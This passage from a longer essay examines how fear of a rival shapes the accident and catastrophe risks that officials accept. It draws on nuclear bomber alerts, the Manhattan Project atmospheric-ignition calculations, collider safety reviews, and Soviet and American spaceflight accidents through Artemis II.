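In 1958 Strategic Air Command began keeping some bombers armed with hydrogen bombs in the air. *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* (Nukestrat, 2004), by the nuclear-weapons researcher Hans Kristensen, attributes this to fear of a surprise attack that could destroy much of the force on the ground. At the programme's height, up to 12 of them were flying at any moment, on routes over Greenland, Spain and the Pacific.

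Officials knew that bombers crash. In early 1961, one broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Documents in the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014) confirm that one of them came dangerously close to exploding. But a press report from the same year, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*, told the public that at worst only the TNT in an unarmed bomb would explode. A safety official at an American weapons laboratory later wrote that such risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known", according to the National Security Archive (2022).

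However, the flights had a better justification than fear. A country whose bombers can survive an attack has less need to launch them at the first alarm. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961, wanted both superpowers to be able to survive a first strike because he thought this would make the balance between them more stable. One bomber circled constantly above the American air base at Thule, in Greenland, to watch its early-warning radar. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked or a cable had failed.

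The alert therefore meant accepting a higher risk of crashes in exchange for a lower risk of war by mistake. But Sagan pointed out in *The Limits of Safety* that if the bomber over Thule had crashed onto the base, headquarters might have lost contact with the radar and the aircraft together and mistaken the accident for an attack.

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven airmen. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland, and the US Navy took almost three months to recover another bomb from the sea. Spain banned further nuclear flights, but the Air Force continued them on a different route.

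Two years later, on 21 January 1968, the bomber monitoring Thule caught fire and crashed on the sea ice. One of the crew died, and its four nuclear bombs broke apart. Denmark, which governed Greenland and had a public policy against nuclear weapons there, was two days from an election. The day after the crash, Strategic Air Command ordered its crews to stop carrying nuclear weapons on alert flights.

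*Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013), an article on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted, says that senior defence officials had been trying for several years to end the flights and that the crash at Thule finally gave them the chance. In 1966 McNamara proposed cancelling the flights to save $123 million a year, arguing that the warning radars now worked and that missiles had made the flights unnecessary. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs objected, and the two sides settled on four bombers a day.

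McNamara's point about missiles was strong. Time's *Defense Strategic Realignment* reported that shortly before Palomares he had announced plans to scrap about two-thirds of the big bombers by 1971, while the number of long-range missiles grew from 1,238 to 1,710. Missiles in silos and submarines could survive an attack without being kept in the air. Keeping armed bombers airborne therefore did less and less to prevent an attack, although the danger of a crash was much the same.

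A lower threat is the least convincing explanation for the order to remove nuclear weapons from Strategic Air Command's routine flights. The Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly in 1968. North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, the *Pueblo*, the day after the order, and a week later communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam. Strategic Air Command still did not put the bombs back.

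None of the other explanations is sufficient alone. The Palomares accident was worse than Thule for people on the ground, yet it did not end the flights. By 1966, missiles and cost had persuaded McNamara to end them, but he got only a reduction. Only the second crash, at Thule, on the territory of another ally, overcame the military's resistance to a change that McNamara's officials already wanted.

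McNamara and the generals had the same intelligence about the Soviet Union and the same accident reports, but reached opposite conclusions about the flights. The Pentagon's Office of Joint History says the Joint Chiefs disagreed with him on many issues, including their wish to preserve American nuclear superiority. They may have feared the Soviet Union more than he did, but they also had bombers to protect from his budget cuts, so the disagreement does not prove that fear made the difference.

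Spain and Denmark faced the same Soviet threat and relied on American protection against it. But their land was under the flight paths, and after the crashes they accepted less risk than Washington did. Spain called a return of the flights "out of the question". Denmark negotiated for four months before reaching a new agreement, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The United States had to agree to consult Denmark before flying nuclear weapons over Greenland or storing them there.

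The ban on armed flights was also reversible. In October 1969 President Nixon secretly sent armed B-52s into the air for several days, as Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri later described. Nixon hoped to frighten the Soviet Union into helping him end the Vietnam War. He accepted the risk of another Thule even though he was not responding to any new Soviet threat.

### Up quickly, down slowly

When a threat rose, American officials could accept more risk within months. They agreed on the Green Run two months after the first Soviet test and chose Nevada as a test site six months after the invasion of South Korea. Accepted risk fell more slowly and less regularly. The decline depended at least as much on how much caution would hinder the weapons program as on the threat, since Hanford could let its fuel cool without losing much plutonium, and the test ban still allowed underground testing.

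The difference may arise partly because a new threat gives people who already want to hurry a good argument for an exception, but nobody has the job of withdrawing it when the threat fades. Hanford became cleaner after 1945 partly because a new agency took over and reviewed what it had inherited. No such review closed the Nevada site to atmospheric tests after the Korean War. Work on radiological weapons in Utah ended because they had become expensive and unpopular.

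Secrecy makes it hard to know how often officials have accepted such risks. The Green Run remained classified until 1986, and other decisions like it may still be.

A very large fall in the threat did eventually have a clear effect on accepted risk. Bombers no longer flew with nuclear weapons after 1969, but they stayed beside their runways, armed and ready to take off within minutes, through every improvement in relations with Moscow. President George H. W. Bush ended that alert in September 1991, a month after a failed coup had left the Soviet Union close to collapse.

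## Risks of destroying everyone: the 1940s calculation on igniting the atmosphere

A crashed bomber or a cloud of radioactive iodine harms some people, but the country survives. A frightened government might accept such risks but still refuse even a small chance of killing everyone, including its own people. American scientists had to consider this possibility during the Second World War, when one of them asked whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere.

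### Whether the air could burn

The question came up at a meeting of physicists in Berkeley, California, which *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) dates to July 1942. Edward Teller hoped to use the heat of an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and produce a far larger explosion. He then wondered whether the same heat would ignite the nitrogen in the air. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on the reactions that power the stars, calculated whether the air could ignite. In a 1991 interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said he had found ignition "incredibly unlikely" and that Oppenheimer accepted this on his return. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) puts the visit to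 Compton in July 1943, but Bethe's account ties it to the Berkeley meeting a year earlier.

Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which in a gas requires a very high temperature. Each fusion releases energy that can heat the surrounding air and cause more fusions. But very hot air also loses energy, because the nuclei pass some of it to electrons, which emit it as radiation that escapes through the transparent air. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it. The safety factor is the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, and the reaction dies out if this ratio is above 1.

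*Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), an official account of Los Alamos, reports that physicists studied the danger carefully early in the project. They assumed that nitrogen fused as readily as theory allowed. Even under that assumption, energy losses exceeded gains by a factor of 60 at about 35 billion degrees. That temperature was 100 times the one at which they expected deuterium to ignite, and a fission bomb was cooler still.

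The best-known version of the calculation is LA-602, a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946, a year after the Trinity test. They deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. For example, they counted every sufficiently violent collision between nitrogen nuclei as a fusion. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The smallest safety factor they found was about 1.6, which they thought uncomfortably low, according to a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023).

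That figure applied only at around 100 billion degrees, and it already included the exaggerations. To heat enough air that far, a bomb would have needed a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, according to the report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Electrons in such a large fireball would also lose energy to light through Compton scattering.

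Konopinski and his co-authors left open a "distant probability" that the fire might spread in some more complicated way, and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds their case convincing but points out that they didn't give a probability of disaster or any result from which to calculate one.

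Later checks removed the remaining doubt. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the analysis, and Breit's group reached essentially the same conclusion. By the 1970s, physicists had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The Livermore weapons laboratory then simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air, more than 10,000 times as powerful as Trinity, using fusion rates well above the measured ones. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), written by the laboratory's director, called a self-sustaining fire "completely impossible".

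The danger was therefore never real. To learn about the effect of threat, we have to ask what the people in charge believed before Trinity and how large a chance of igniting the atmosphere they would have accepted.

### Compton's three in a million

The only number comes second-hand from Compton. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an article about a conversation with him in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She wrote that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth was greater than about three in a million. By her account, the calculated figure was slightly less, so the work went on. She also quoted him on Oppenheimer's visit: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run the chance" of ending mankind.

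These two statements do not fit together well, because the remark about slavery, taken literally, rules out accepting any chance of extinction, while the limit allows a small one. But both imply that human extinction would be far worse than defeat, the reverse of "Better dead than Red".

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. That is less than half the number of people killed in American military aviation accidents at home during the war. A country at war might well accept that risk if it considered only the expected number of deaths.

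The threshold formula makes Compton's limit look even stricter. Suppose the bomb reduced the chance of a Nazi victory by 10 percentage points. A limit of three in a million would then imply that a Nazi victory was only about as bad as 70,000 deaths, although the Nazis murdered millions. If Compton had thought it as bad as 23 million deaths, a hundredth of the world's population, the formula would have given a limit of one in a thousand, more than 300 times his. His limit makes sense if he also counted all the people who would never be born, but he may equally have just named a very small number.

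Compton may never have set a limit on the acceptable risk. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. Nautilus adds that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. Even if Buck took those quotations from the memoir, they would still express Compton's opinions.

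Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure because, as far as he knows, Compton never corrected Buck's article, even though it made him look willing to gamble with everyone's life. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. This time Bethe suggested that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head", rather than that Buck had misunderstood him. Bethe had also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. If so, Compton could have had a limit in mind, but he could not have compared it with a calculated risk, because nobody had calculated one.

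Bethe may have grown more certain over the years. After the war he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported. He said only later that it was impossible. Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and played down the concern in 1945. Daniel Ellsberg has argued that the scientists were more worried than they later admitted, though Wellerstein does not accept his whole case. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because physicists had extrapolated further from known facts for that test. Teller was trying to reassure people about the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to exaggerate the difference.

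By the time of Trinity, most of the physicists seem to have thought that the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, in which case they were not accepting a risk that it would. Fermi took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, but Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension. Bethe worried instead that the bomb would fail, because he had helped to design the part that started the chain reaction.

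The timing makes it hard to treat the story as a gamble against Hitler. Teller warned in 1942 that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, when American scientists still feared a German bomb. Theoretical work could not ignite anything, so they could continue it without running that risk while they checked the danger. By the time they exploded a bomb, Germany had surrendered, and they no longer faced a choice between Nazi slavery and the end of mankind.

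### What Hitler heard

A similar fear arose in Germany. In 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed officials on the possibility of a uranium bomb. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked him whether a chain reaction would certainly stop once it had started, and got no clear answer. Speer recalled in his memoirs that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the idea that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star. Hitler sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

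German officials gave up on a bomb because their scientists doubted that they could deliver one in time to affect the war, not because of the risk of igniting the atmosphere. The money went to rockets. Speer's story therefore does not show that Hitler refused a risk that the Americans accepted. Speer also published it more than two decades after the war, and he described a question that nobody had answered, whereas the American physicists had calculated an answer. At most, the story suggests that a ruler fighting for survival could still dislike the thought of destroying everything, himself included.

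### Physicists without an enemy

Particle physicists have assessed a risk of destroying the world when they faced no adversary. In 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started a new collider, some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the nuclei it touched into more of its own form of matter until it had consumed the earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think that no such particle could arise, but two groups also looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

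A panel working for Brookhaven and another from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, looked for natural versions of the experiment. The Brookhaven panel, which included the physicist Wit Busza, used the Moon. Cosmic rays have struck it for 4.5 billion years, sometimes with enough energy to make strangelets if strangelets are possible. The Moon still exists, so the chance that any one collision starts a disaster must be small. The CERN panel reasoned similarly from the rate at which stars explode.

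Kent collected the resulting limits on the risk over the collider's planned ten-year life and multiplied them by a world population of six billion:

| Limit on the chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|
| Brookhaven panel, most cautious assumptions: 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| CERN panel, main result: 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven panel, least cautious assumptions: 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |

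The first version of the Brookhaven panel's paper had weaker limits, including one of about 1 in 10,000 that the panel said left "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN panel wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, but under the panel's own limit, a disaster over that period could have been more likely than not.

These are upper limits, and the true risk may well be zero. Kent objects that the physicists presented the limits as reassuring in themselves. He doubts that anyone would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He also compares the limits with British rules on nuclear waste, under which a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people was unacceptable. Applying the same standard to a risk of killing everyone on Earth would require a limit of about one in a thousand trillion per year, or far lower if future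 generations count.

The CERN panel's leader, Alvaro de Rujula, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. A better reply, which Kent partly accepts, is that knowledge has value and might justify a tiny risk. But anyone who argues this is claiming that the risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible. After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven panel removed its reassuring descriptions and said it would not judge what level of risk was acceptable, though it still thought theory alone made a catastrophe incredible. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not seek new government approval for the experiment based on the revised paper.

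Smaller numbers appeared in the later debate over CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a figure says little about the real risk. An expert's calculation gives the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. The full risk is therefore

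(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. A more precise calculation would barely change the total. Independent checks would help because they make an undetected flaw less likely.

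The same reasoning applies to the bomb. Given those figures for a flawed argument, even a calculation that ruled out ignition would have left a risk of one in a million, a third of Compton's supposed limit. If the chance of a flaw had been one in a hundred, the risk would have exceeded the limit. The physicists' deliberate exaggerations protected them against errors in the fusion rate, but much less against a way of burning they had not thought of.

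### What an enemy added

The collider shows that people can proceed with a poorly bounded risk to everyone without fearing an adversary. Its builders had an expensive machine to run and questions they wanted to answer. The Brookhaven panel was comfortable with a limit of 1 in 10,000, which, taken at face value, is more than 30 times Compton's wartime limit. If threat were the main reason people tolerate such risks, we would expect the wartime limit to be higher.

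But the two numbers measure different things. Compton's, if he set one, was the highest estimated risk he would accept, while the Brookhaven figure was the highest risk consistent with the Moon's survival. The Brookhaven panel had already dismissed the danger on theoretical grounds. The weapons physicists also worked in secret and raised the alarm themselves, whereas the collider reviews responded to public concern.

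The bomb tests that followed the war offer a closer comparison. In March 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe about a planned underwater explosion, which he feared might start fusion in the sea. He found the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe "exceedingly weak". The United States was no longer at war, and it went ahead with the explosion that July. Five years later, when the Soviet Union was also making atomic bombs, Teller had Breit recheck the danger. Teller became more thorough even though the threat had grown, perhaps because a calculation delayed the hydrogen bomb programme so little.

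The physicists went ahead in both war and peace mainly because they trusted their calculations. If Bethe had found a 1% chance of ignition in 1942 and could not reduce it, the decision would have been a much harder test of whether fear of an enemy would lead them to accept the risk. Compton never faced that choice, but his remark about slavery suggests that he would have stopped.

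## Rockets and crewed spaceflight: the rival or the deadline?

Rocket managers know that a rocket may explode or a cabin may lose its air, and they accept that risk when they launch. They cannot rule it out by calculation, as the physicists did with the risk of igniting the atmosphere. They also work to deadlines, so either the rival or the deadline could make them hurry. If they fear the rival, they would be expected to hurry less when it has a setback. Fear of missing a deadline would make them hurry whatever the rival does, even if there were no rival.

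### A missile for the anniversary

In 1960 the Soviet Union had good military reasons to want a new missile. The United States had stationed missiles within reach of Soviet cities, and the existing Soviet intercontinental missile, the R-7A, took more than 20 hours to prepare for launch, according to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute. Its replacement, the R-16, could be kept ready to launch for much longer, but it burned toxic, corrosive propellants that ignite on contact with each other.

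Engineers had planned the missile's first launch for July 1961 and were ahead of schedule, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, which relies on a history by the Soviet rocket designer Boris Chertok. Then Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who headed the programme, decided to launch by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. The chief designer, Mikhail Yangel, reluctantly agreed to deliver the missile that September, with many technical problems unsolved. Aerospaceweb's article *Nedelin Disaster* adds that both men hoped to please Khrushchev.

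More faults appeared on the launch pad after the crew had fuelled the missile. Draining it would probably have made them miss the date, so they made repairs with the tanks full and about 250 people nearby. On 24 October, after a series of errors, including a wrongly set switch, the second-stage engine fired into the full tanks below it. The Space Review puts the deaths at between 60 and 150. Nedelin was among the dead. He had stayed near the missile, which suggests that he badly underestimated the danger. The government announced that he had died in a plane crash, and the Soviet press did not describe the explosion until 1989, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*.

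Fear of the United States explains why the Soviet Union built the R-16, but not why the missile had to fly by November. Delaying the first test until the following summer would not have led the Americans to attack. Even after the deaths of their colleagues and the work of correcting the faults, Yangel's engineers launched the next R-16 in February 1961, five months ahead of the original plan. Chertok is not a neutral witness, since he worked for Yangel's main competitor, Sergei Korolev. But the anniversary appears in both accounts, and neither includes any news from America that autumn that would explain the rush.

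### Three men in a cabin for one

Korolev's own bureau took a different kind of risk with Voskhod 1, the first spacecraft to carry more than one person. Korolev was developing a new ship, Soyuz, that could not fly before 1965, and the Americans were preparing the two-man Gemini. By November 1963 he had a plan to convert the one-man Vostok to carry three people within a year, according to Drew Ex Machina's *50 Years Ago Today the Mission of Voskhod 1*. The converted ship would fly before Gemini and carry as many people as Apollo, years earlier.

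To fit three men in the cabin, the designers left out the pressure suits and ejection seats. If the cabin leaked, the crew would die. The Air Force objected fiercely. Its chief of cosmonaut training, Nikolai Kamanin, was apparently the last to give in to Korolev, according to RussianSpaceWeb. Engineers argued that the cabin had held its air on practically every Vostok flight, but only six people had flown in a Vostok. Even if each flight had carried a 10% chance of a leak, there would have been more than a 50% chance of six flights without one.

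Popular accounts say that Khrushchev demanded a three-man crew when he heard of the American plans. RussianSpaceWeb's *Voskhod* questions this because the story doesn't explain why he asked for exactly three, unless Korolev had already told him what might fit. The limited power of Korolev's launchers was apparently his main reason for modifying an old ship instead of building a new one, according to *The Partnership*, a NASA history reprinted by Apollo Explorer. That explains the cramped cabin but not the hurry, since he could have waited for Soyuz.

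The three men came home safely in October 1964, five months before the first crewed Gemini flight. Of all these cases, Voskhod comes closest to a risk that the rival caused directly, because the Gemini schedule set its deadline. But the Soviet Union stood to lose prestige, not security. Soviet crews also kept flying without pressure suits after the original reason for it had passed. They were still doing so in June 1971, after Americans had landed on the Moon three times, when a valve opened on Soyuz 11 and three cosmonauts died as their cabin lost its air.

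### Soyuz 1 and the list of 203 faults

Soyuz was far from ready when it first carried a man. All three earlier flights attempted without a crew had gone wrong. The first ship went out of control in November 1966 and never landed, the second caught fire on the launch pad in December, and the third came down in February 1967 with a hole burned in its heat shield and sank through the ice of the Aral Sea. Vasily Mishin, who had taken over after Korolev's death, and the state commission still approved a flight by Vladimir Komarov, which launched on 23 April. A solar panel failed to open, the commission called off the launch of a second ship that was to dock with his, and Komarov died the next day when his parachute failed.

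According to a well-known story, engineers and cosmonauts listed 203 faults in a memo before the launch, and officials suppressed it. The best-known version comes from a biography of the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony, who relied on a former KGB officer's memories three decades later. Historians of the Soviet programme have criticised that account, and no copy of the memo has been found. The number may be wrong or invented. The argument holds without it, because the commission already had evidence from three failed test flights that the ship was dangerous.

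The usual explanation for the haste is that the Soviet Union was falling behind. No Soviet crew had flown for two years, while the United States had flown ten Gemini crews. But the Apollo 1 fire had grounded the Americans in January 1967, and in April nobody expected them back in space soon. If Soviet leaders had been worried only about American progress, they could have used the pause for another uncrewed test. Many writers blame pressure for a success to celebrate on May Day in the revolution's fiftieth anniversary year. The pause in American flights makes this more believable, although Soviet leaders might also have seen it as a chance to catch up.

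Komarov's death made Soviet managers more careful. They waited 18 months before flying another crew, even though the Americans were getting closer to reaching the Moon.

### Fire on the launch pad

The Apollo 1 fire killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on 27 January 1967. *NASA Makes a “Course Correction” for the Artemis Program* (2026) recounts that an electrical spark started the fire in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and that the pressure inside held the inward-opening hatch shut.

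NASA knew that things burn fiercely in pure oxygen, but oxygen made the cabin lighter and simpler, and every Mercury and Gemini crew had used it safely. In 1966 an executive at General Electric warned Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, about the danger of fire. Shea replied that he thought there was enough margin to keep one from starting. He had accepted a risk, but he probably thought it was much smaller than it was. Nobody classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel. The astronaut Frank Borman, who helped investigate, told Congress that none of them had fully understood how dangerous the oxygen was when combined with so much flammable material.

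The investigators of the Apollo 1 fire criticised the wiring, the materials and the quality of the work. Much of that work was hurried because President Kennedy had promised to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. He made the promise in May 1961, six weeks after Gagarin became the first person in space. The Soviet Union was therefore an indirect cause of the fire, but there is little sign that news of Soviet progress affected how anyone prepared for the launch rehearsal.

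After the Apollo 1 fire in January 1967, NASA flew no astronauts for more than 20 months. It fitted a hatch that opened outwards, removed flammable materials and replaced some of the cabin's oxygen with nitrogen for use on the launch pad. Congress set up an independent safety panel. The Soviet Union was still racing, so these decisions are hard to explain if fear of losing governed NASA. They are easier to explain by the end-of-decade deadline for a Moon landing, which was still almost three years away in early 1967.

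### Apollo 8

By August 1968 there was less time left. The first lunar lander due to carry astronauts had reached Florida in June with many faults, and NASA engineers did not expect it to fly until 1969. George Low, who had replaced Shea, proposed sending the Apollo crew after next around the Moon without it. According to NASA's *50 Years Ago*, he presented the idea on 9 August to officials from the agency's three crewed-flight centres, who saw no technical obstacle that would rule it out. Jerry Bostick, a flight controller, told PBS that he first thought the plan was "crazy".

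Before Apollo 8, the Saturn V rocket had flown only twice, and on the second flight, in April, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart. Once in lunar orbit, the crew would depend on a single engine to get home, with no lander as a backup. When an explosion crippled Apollo 13 in 1970, its crew used the lander's engine to return to Earth. The same explosion on Apollo 8 would almost certainly have killed the crew.

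NASA's managers do not seem to have based their decisions on any estimate of the probability of losing the crew. Apollo's design goals were a 99.9% chance of bringing each crew back and a 90% chance of completing each mission, but these were targets rather than estimates. Will Willoughby, who ran reliability for Apollo, later said that an early estimate had put the chance of a successful landing and return below 5%, and that NASA's leaders disliked the number so much that the agency largely stopped making such estimates. A few days before the launch of Apollo 8, NASA's director of safety, Jerome Lederer, said that the rocket and spacecraft had 5.6 million parts, so even if 99.9% of them worked, NASA should expect 5,600 defects. Chris Kraft, the head of flight operations, reportedly told Borman's wife that her husband's chances were about fifty-fifty. That figure comes from memories of a private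 conversation, and Kraft probably would not have supported the flight if he had meant it as a considered estimate.

Borman, who commanded Apollo 8, recalled Deke Slayton, the head of the astronaut office, telling him that the CIA expected a Soviet flight past the Moon before the end of the year. Decades later he still said that this was why his mission changed, "because, after all, the Apollo program was just a battle in the cold war" (quoted in Air & Space Magazine's *To Boldly Go*).

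Documents from 1968 emphasize the lander more. According to a NASA chronology reprinted by Apollo Explorer, events in June and July convinced Low that he had to fly this Saturn V in 1968 to meet the end-of-decade goal. He initially saw the lunar flight as a backup in case the lander was late. Officials in Houston had been trying since the spring to send a later test flight closer to the Moon, according to American Spacecraft's *Tastes of Triumph*. The Space Review notes that many claims of direct Soviet influence rest on memoirs and interviews rather than documents.

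The documents may be incomplete, however. That year Low told his assistant to destroy one memo and keep no copy for his files. Newly released papers show that the CIA was regularly briefing NASA's administrator, James Webb, on Soviet plans for a lunar flight. The Space Review's *Inconstant Moon* still treats the effect of this intelligence on Apollo's schedule as an open question.

Webb knew as much as anyone at NASA about the Soviet programme, yet he was shocked and reluctant to agree when his deputies put the plan to him while he was at a conference in Vienna. Low, whose job was to deliver a landing by the end of 1969, pushed hardest for the flight. If the Soviet threat had been the main reason for it, Webb would probably have been more enthusiastic.

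NASA also left itself ways to back out. On 19 August it announced only that Apollo 8 would fly without a lander, with low Earth orbit as the basic plan. It kept a lunar flight as an option and confirmed it in November, after Apollo 7 had tested the spacecraft in October. The uncrewed Soviet ship Zond 5 flew around the Moon in September, too late to have inspired Low's proposal, but NASA says it "may have provided additional pressure" on the final decision.

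Apollo 8 reached lunar orbit on Christmas Eve and returned safely. NASA seems to have sent it mainly because the lunar lander was late, and the Soviet flights seem to have made approval easier. But the lander was late only relative to a deadline that Kennedy had chosen with the Soviet Union in mind. In 1961 he had asked for a goal that the United States could reach first, and seven years later Low was protecting that deadline regardless of what the CIA reported that month.

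### The shuttle, without a close rival

NASA's next fatal accidents happened when nobody was close to beating it. The night before *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching. They feared the rubber seals in the boosters would stiffen in the cold and let hot gas escape. A NASA manager asked whether they expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and a seal failed the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

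The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked how likely NASA had thought it was to lose a shuttle on a given flight. Working engineers said around 1 in 100. Managers gave odds as low as 1 in 100,000, at which NASA could launch a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expect to lose one. The shuttle flew 135 times and NASA lost two, or about 1 in 68. A later NASA study put the risk on the earliest flights at roughly 1 in 10, so even the engineers had been too optimistic.

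If the managers believed their own estimate of the risk, they underestimated the danger rather than knowingly accepting it, and fear of an adversary isn't needed to explain that mistake. NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising cheap, frequent flights. It once planned 24 a year, but flew nine in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986. The commission devoted a chapter of its report to the pressure this created. Europe's Ariane rocket competed with the shuttle for satellite launches, but that rivalry was commercial, and the Soviet Union had no shuttle in service. The night before the launch, the engineers and managers argued about temperature and about who had the burden of proof.

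By 2003, when NASA lost *Columbia*, Russia had become its partner in building the International Space Station. A piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage from military satellites or telescopes, but managers, who had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem, refused. The wing failed on re-entry and seven more astronauts died. There are no risk estimates from the two groups that differ as starkly as those Feynman reported, but the deadline was even clearer. NASA had promised to launch a key part of the station by 19 February 2004, and investigators found that managers had a screensaver counting down to that date. Treating the foam as a serious danger would have delayed the flights needed before that launch.

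A deadline can therefore lead managers to accept more accident risk even without a rival. A rival can still contribute by adding a deadline or making an existing one harder to move. We can't tell from the accident records which kind of pressure is worse. The shuttle was also complex and tightly coupled, in Perrow's terms, and might have failed even without schedule pressure.

### Artemis and China

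Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, faces both kinds of pressure. In 2019, the first Trump administration announced a landing date of 2024, which has since slipped to 2028. China says it will land its own astronauts before 2030.

In September 2025 Jim Bridenstine, a former head of NASA, told the Senate that the United States was "highly unlikely" to return to the Moon before China got there. The next day Sean Duffy, then the acting administrator, told NASA's staff that they would beat China and do so safely. But he added that "sometimes we can let safety be the enemy of making progress", according to *Duffy: “I’ll Be Damned” If U.S. Doesn’t Beat China Back to the Moon* (2025). He was openly connecting the rivalry with tolerating more risk. In October Duffy reopened the contract for the lunar lander because SpaceX was behind schedule. Behind the Black's *Fake blather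 from NASA administrator Sean Duffy to hide more Artemis delays* quotes him explaining that the country was in a race against China, and that he and the President wanted to land during this presidential term.

NASA had made its most disputed safety decision before that. The Orion capsule's heat shield cracked in more than 100 places on an uncrewed flight in 2022, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*. After investigating for about two years, NASA decided to fly a crew with a shield of the same material and change the capsule's re-entry path to reduce the stress on the shield. An expert told Scientific American that NASA knew how to make a different shield but fitting one would have caused "even further schedule slippage".

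Specialists disagreed about whether this was reasonable. Dan Rasky, a heat-shield engineer who had just retired from NASA, called the decision "reckless" in The New York Times' *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission*. The former astronaut Charles Camarda thought the reasoning was the same as before *Challenger*. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had served on an independent review of the damage. He told CNN, in a report that KQ2 carried, that NASA would not want to give its astronauts this shield, but that he thought the agency understood the problem. Francesco Panerai, an aerospace engineer at the University of Illinois, was at first surprised by the damage but then persuaded by the data, according to The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*.

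Jared Isaacman, who became NASA administrator in December 2025, reviewed the decision to keep the heat shield and upheld it. Artemis II took off on 1 April 2026, and its four astronauts flew around the Moon and came home safely. One safe return does not show that the shield was safe enough, since a shield with a 5% chance of failing would also work 19 times out of 20. Those who defended the shield in public cited engineering data and the drawbacks of delay. China was at most one reason to avoid delay.

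NASA became more careful with the next mission, Artemis III, which was supposed to land on the Moon. In February 2026, the safety panel that Congress set up after the Apollo 1 fire warned about the mission's "stacking of firsts": a new lander, refuelling in space, new spacesuits and a first landing at the lunar south pole. *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* reports that the panel wanted to be sure schedule pressure would not override sensible precautions. Two days after the panel's report, Isaacman turned Artemis III into a test in Earth orbit, where the crew will practise docking with one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building. He said that competition was good but that the change was common sense with or without a rival.

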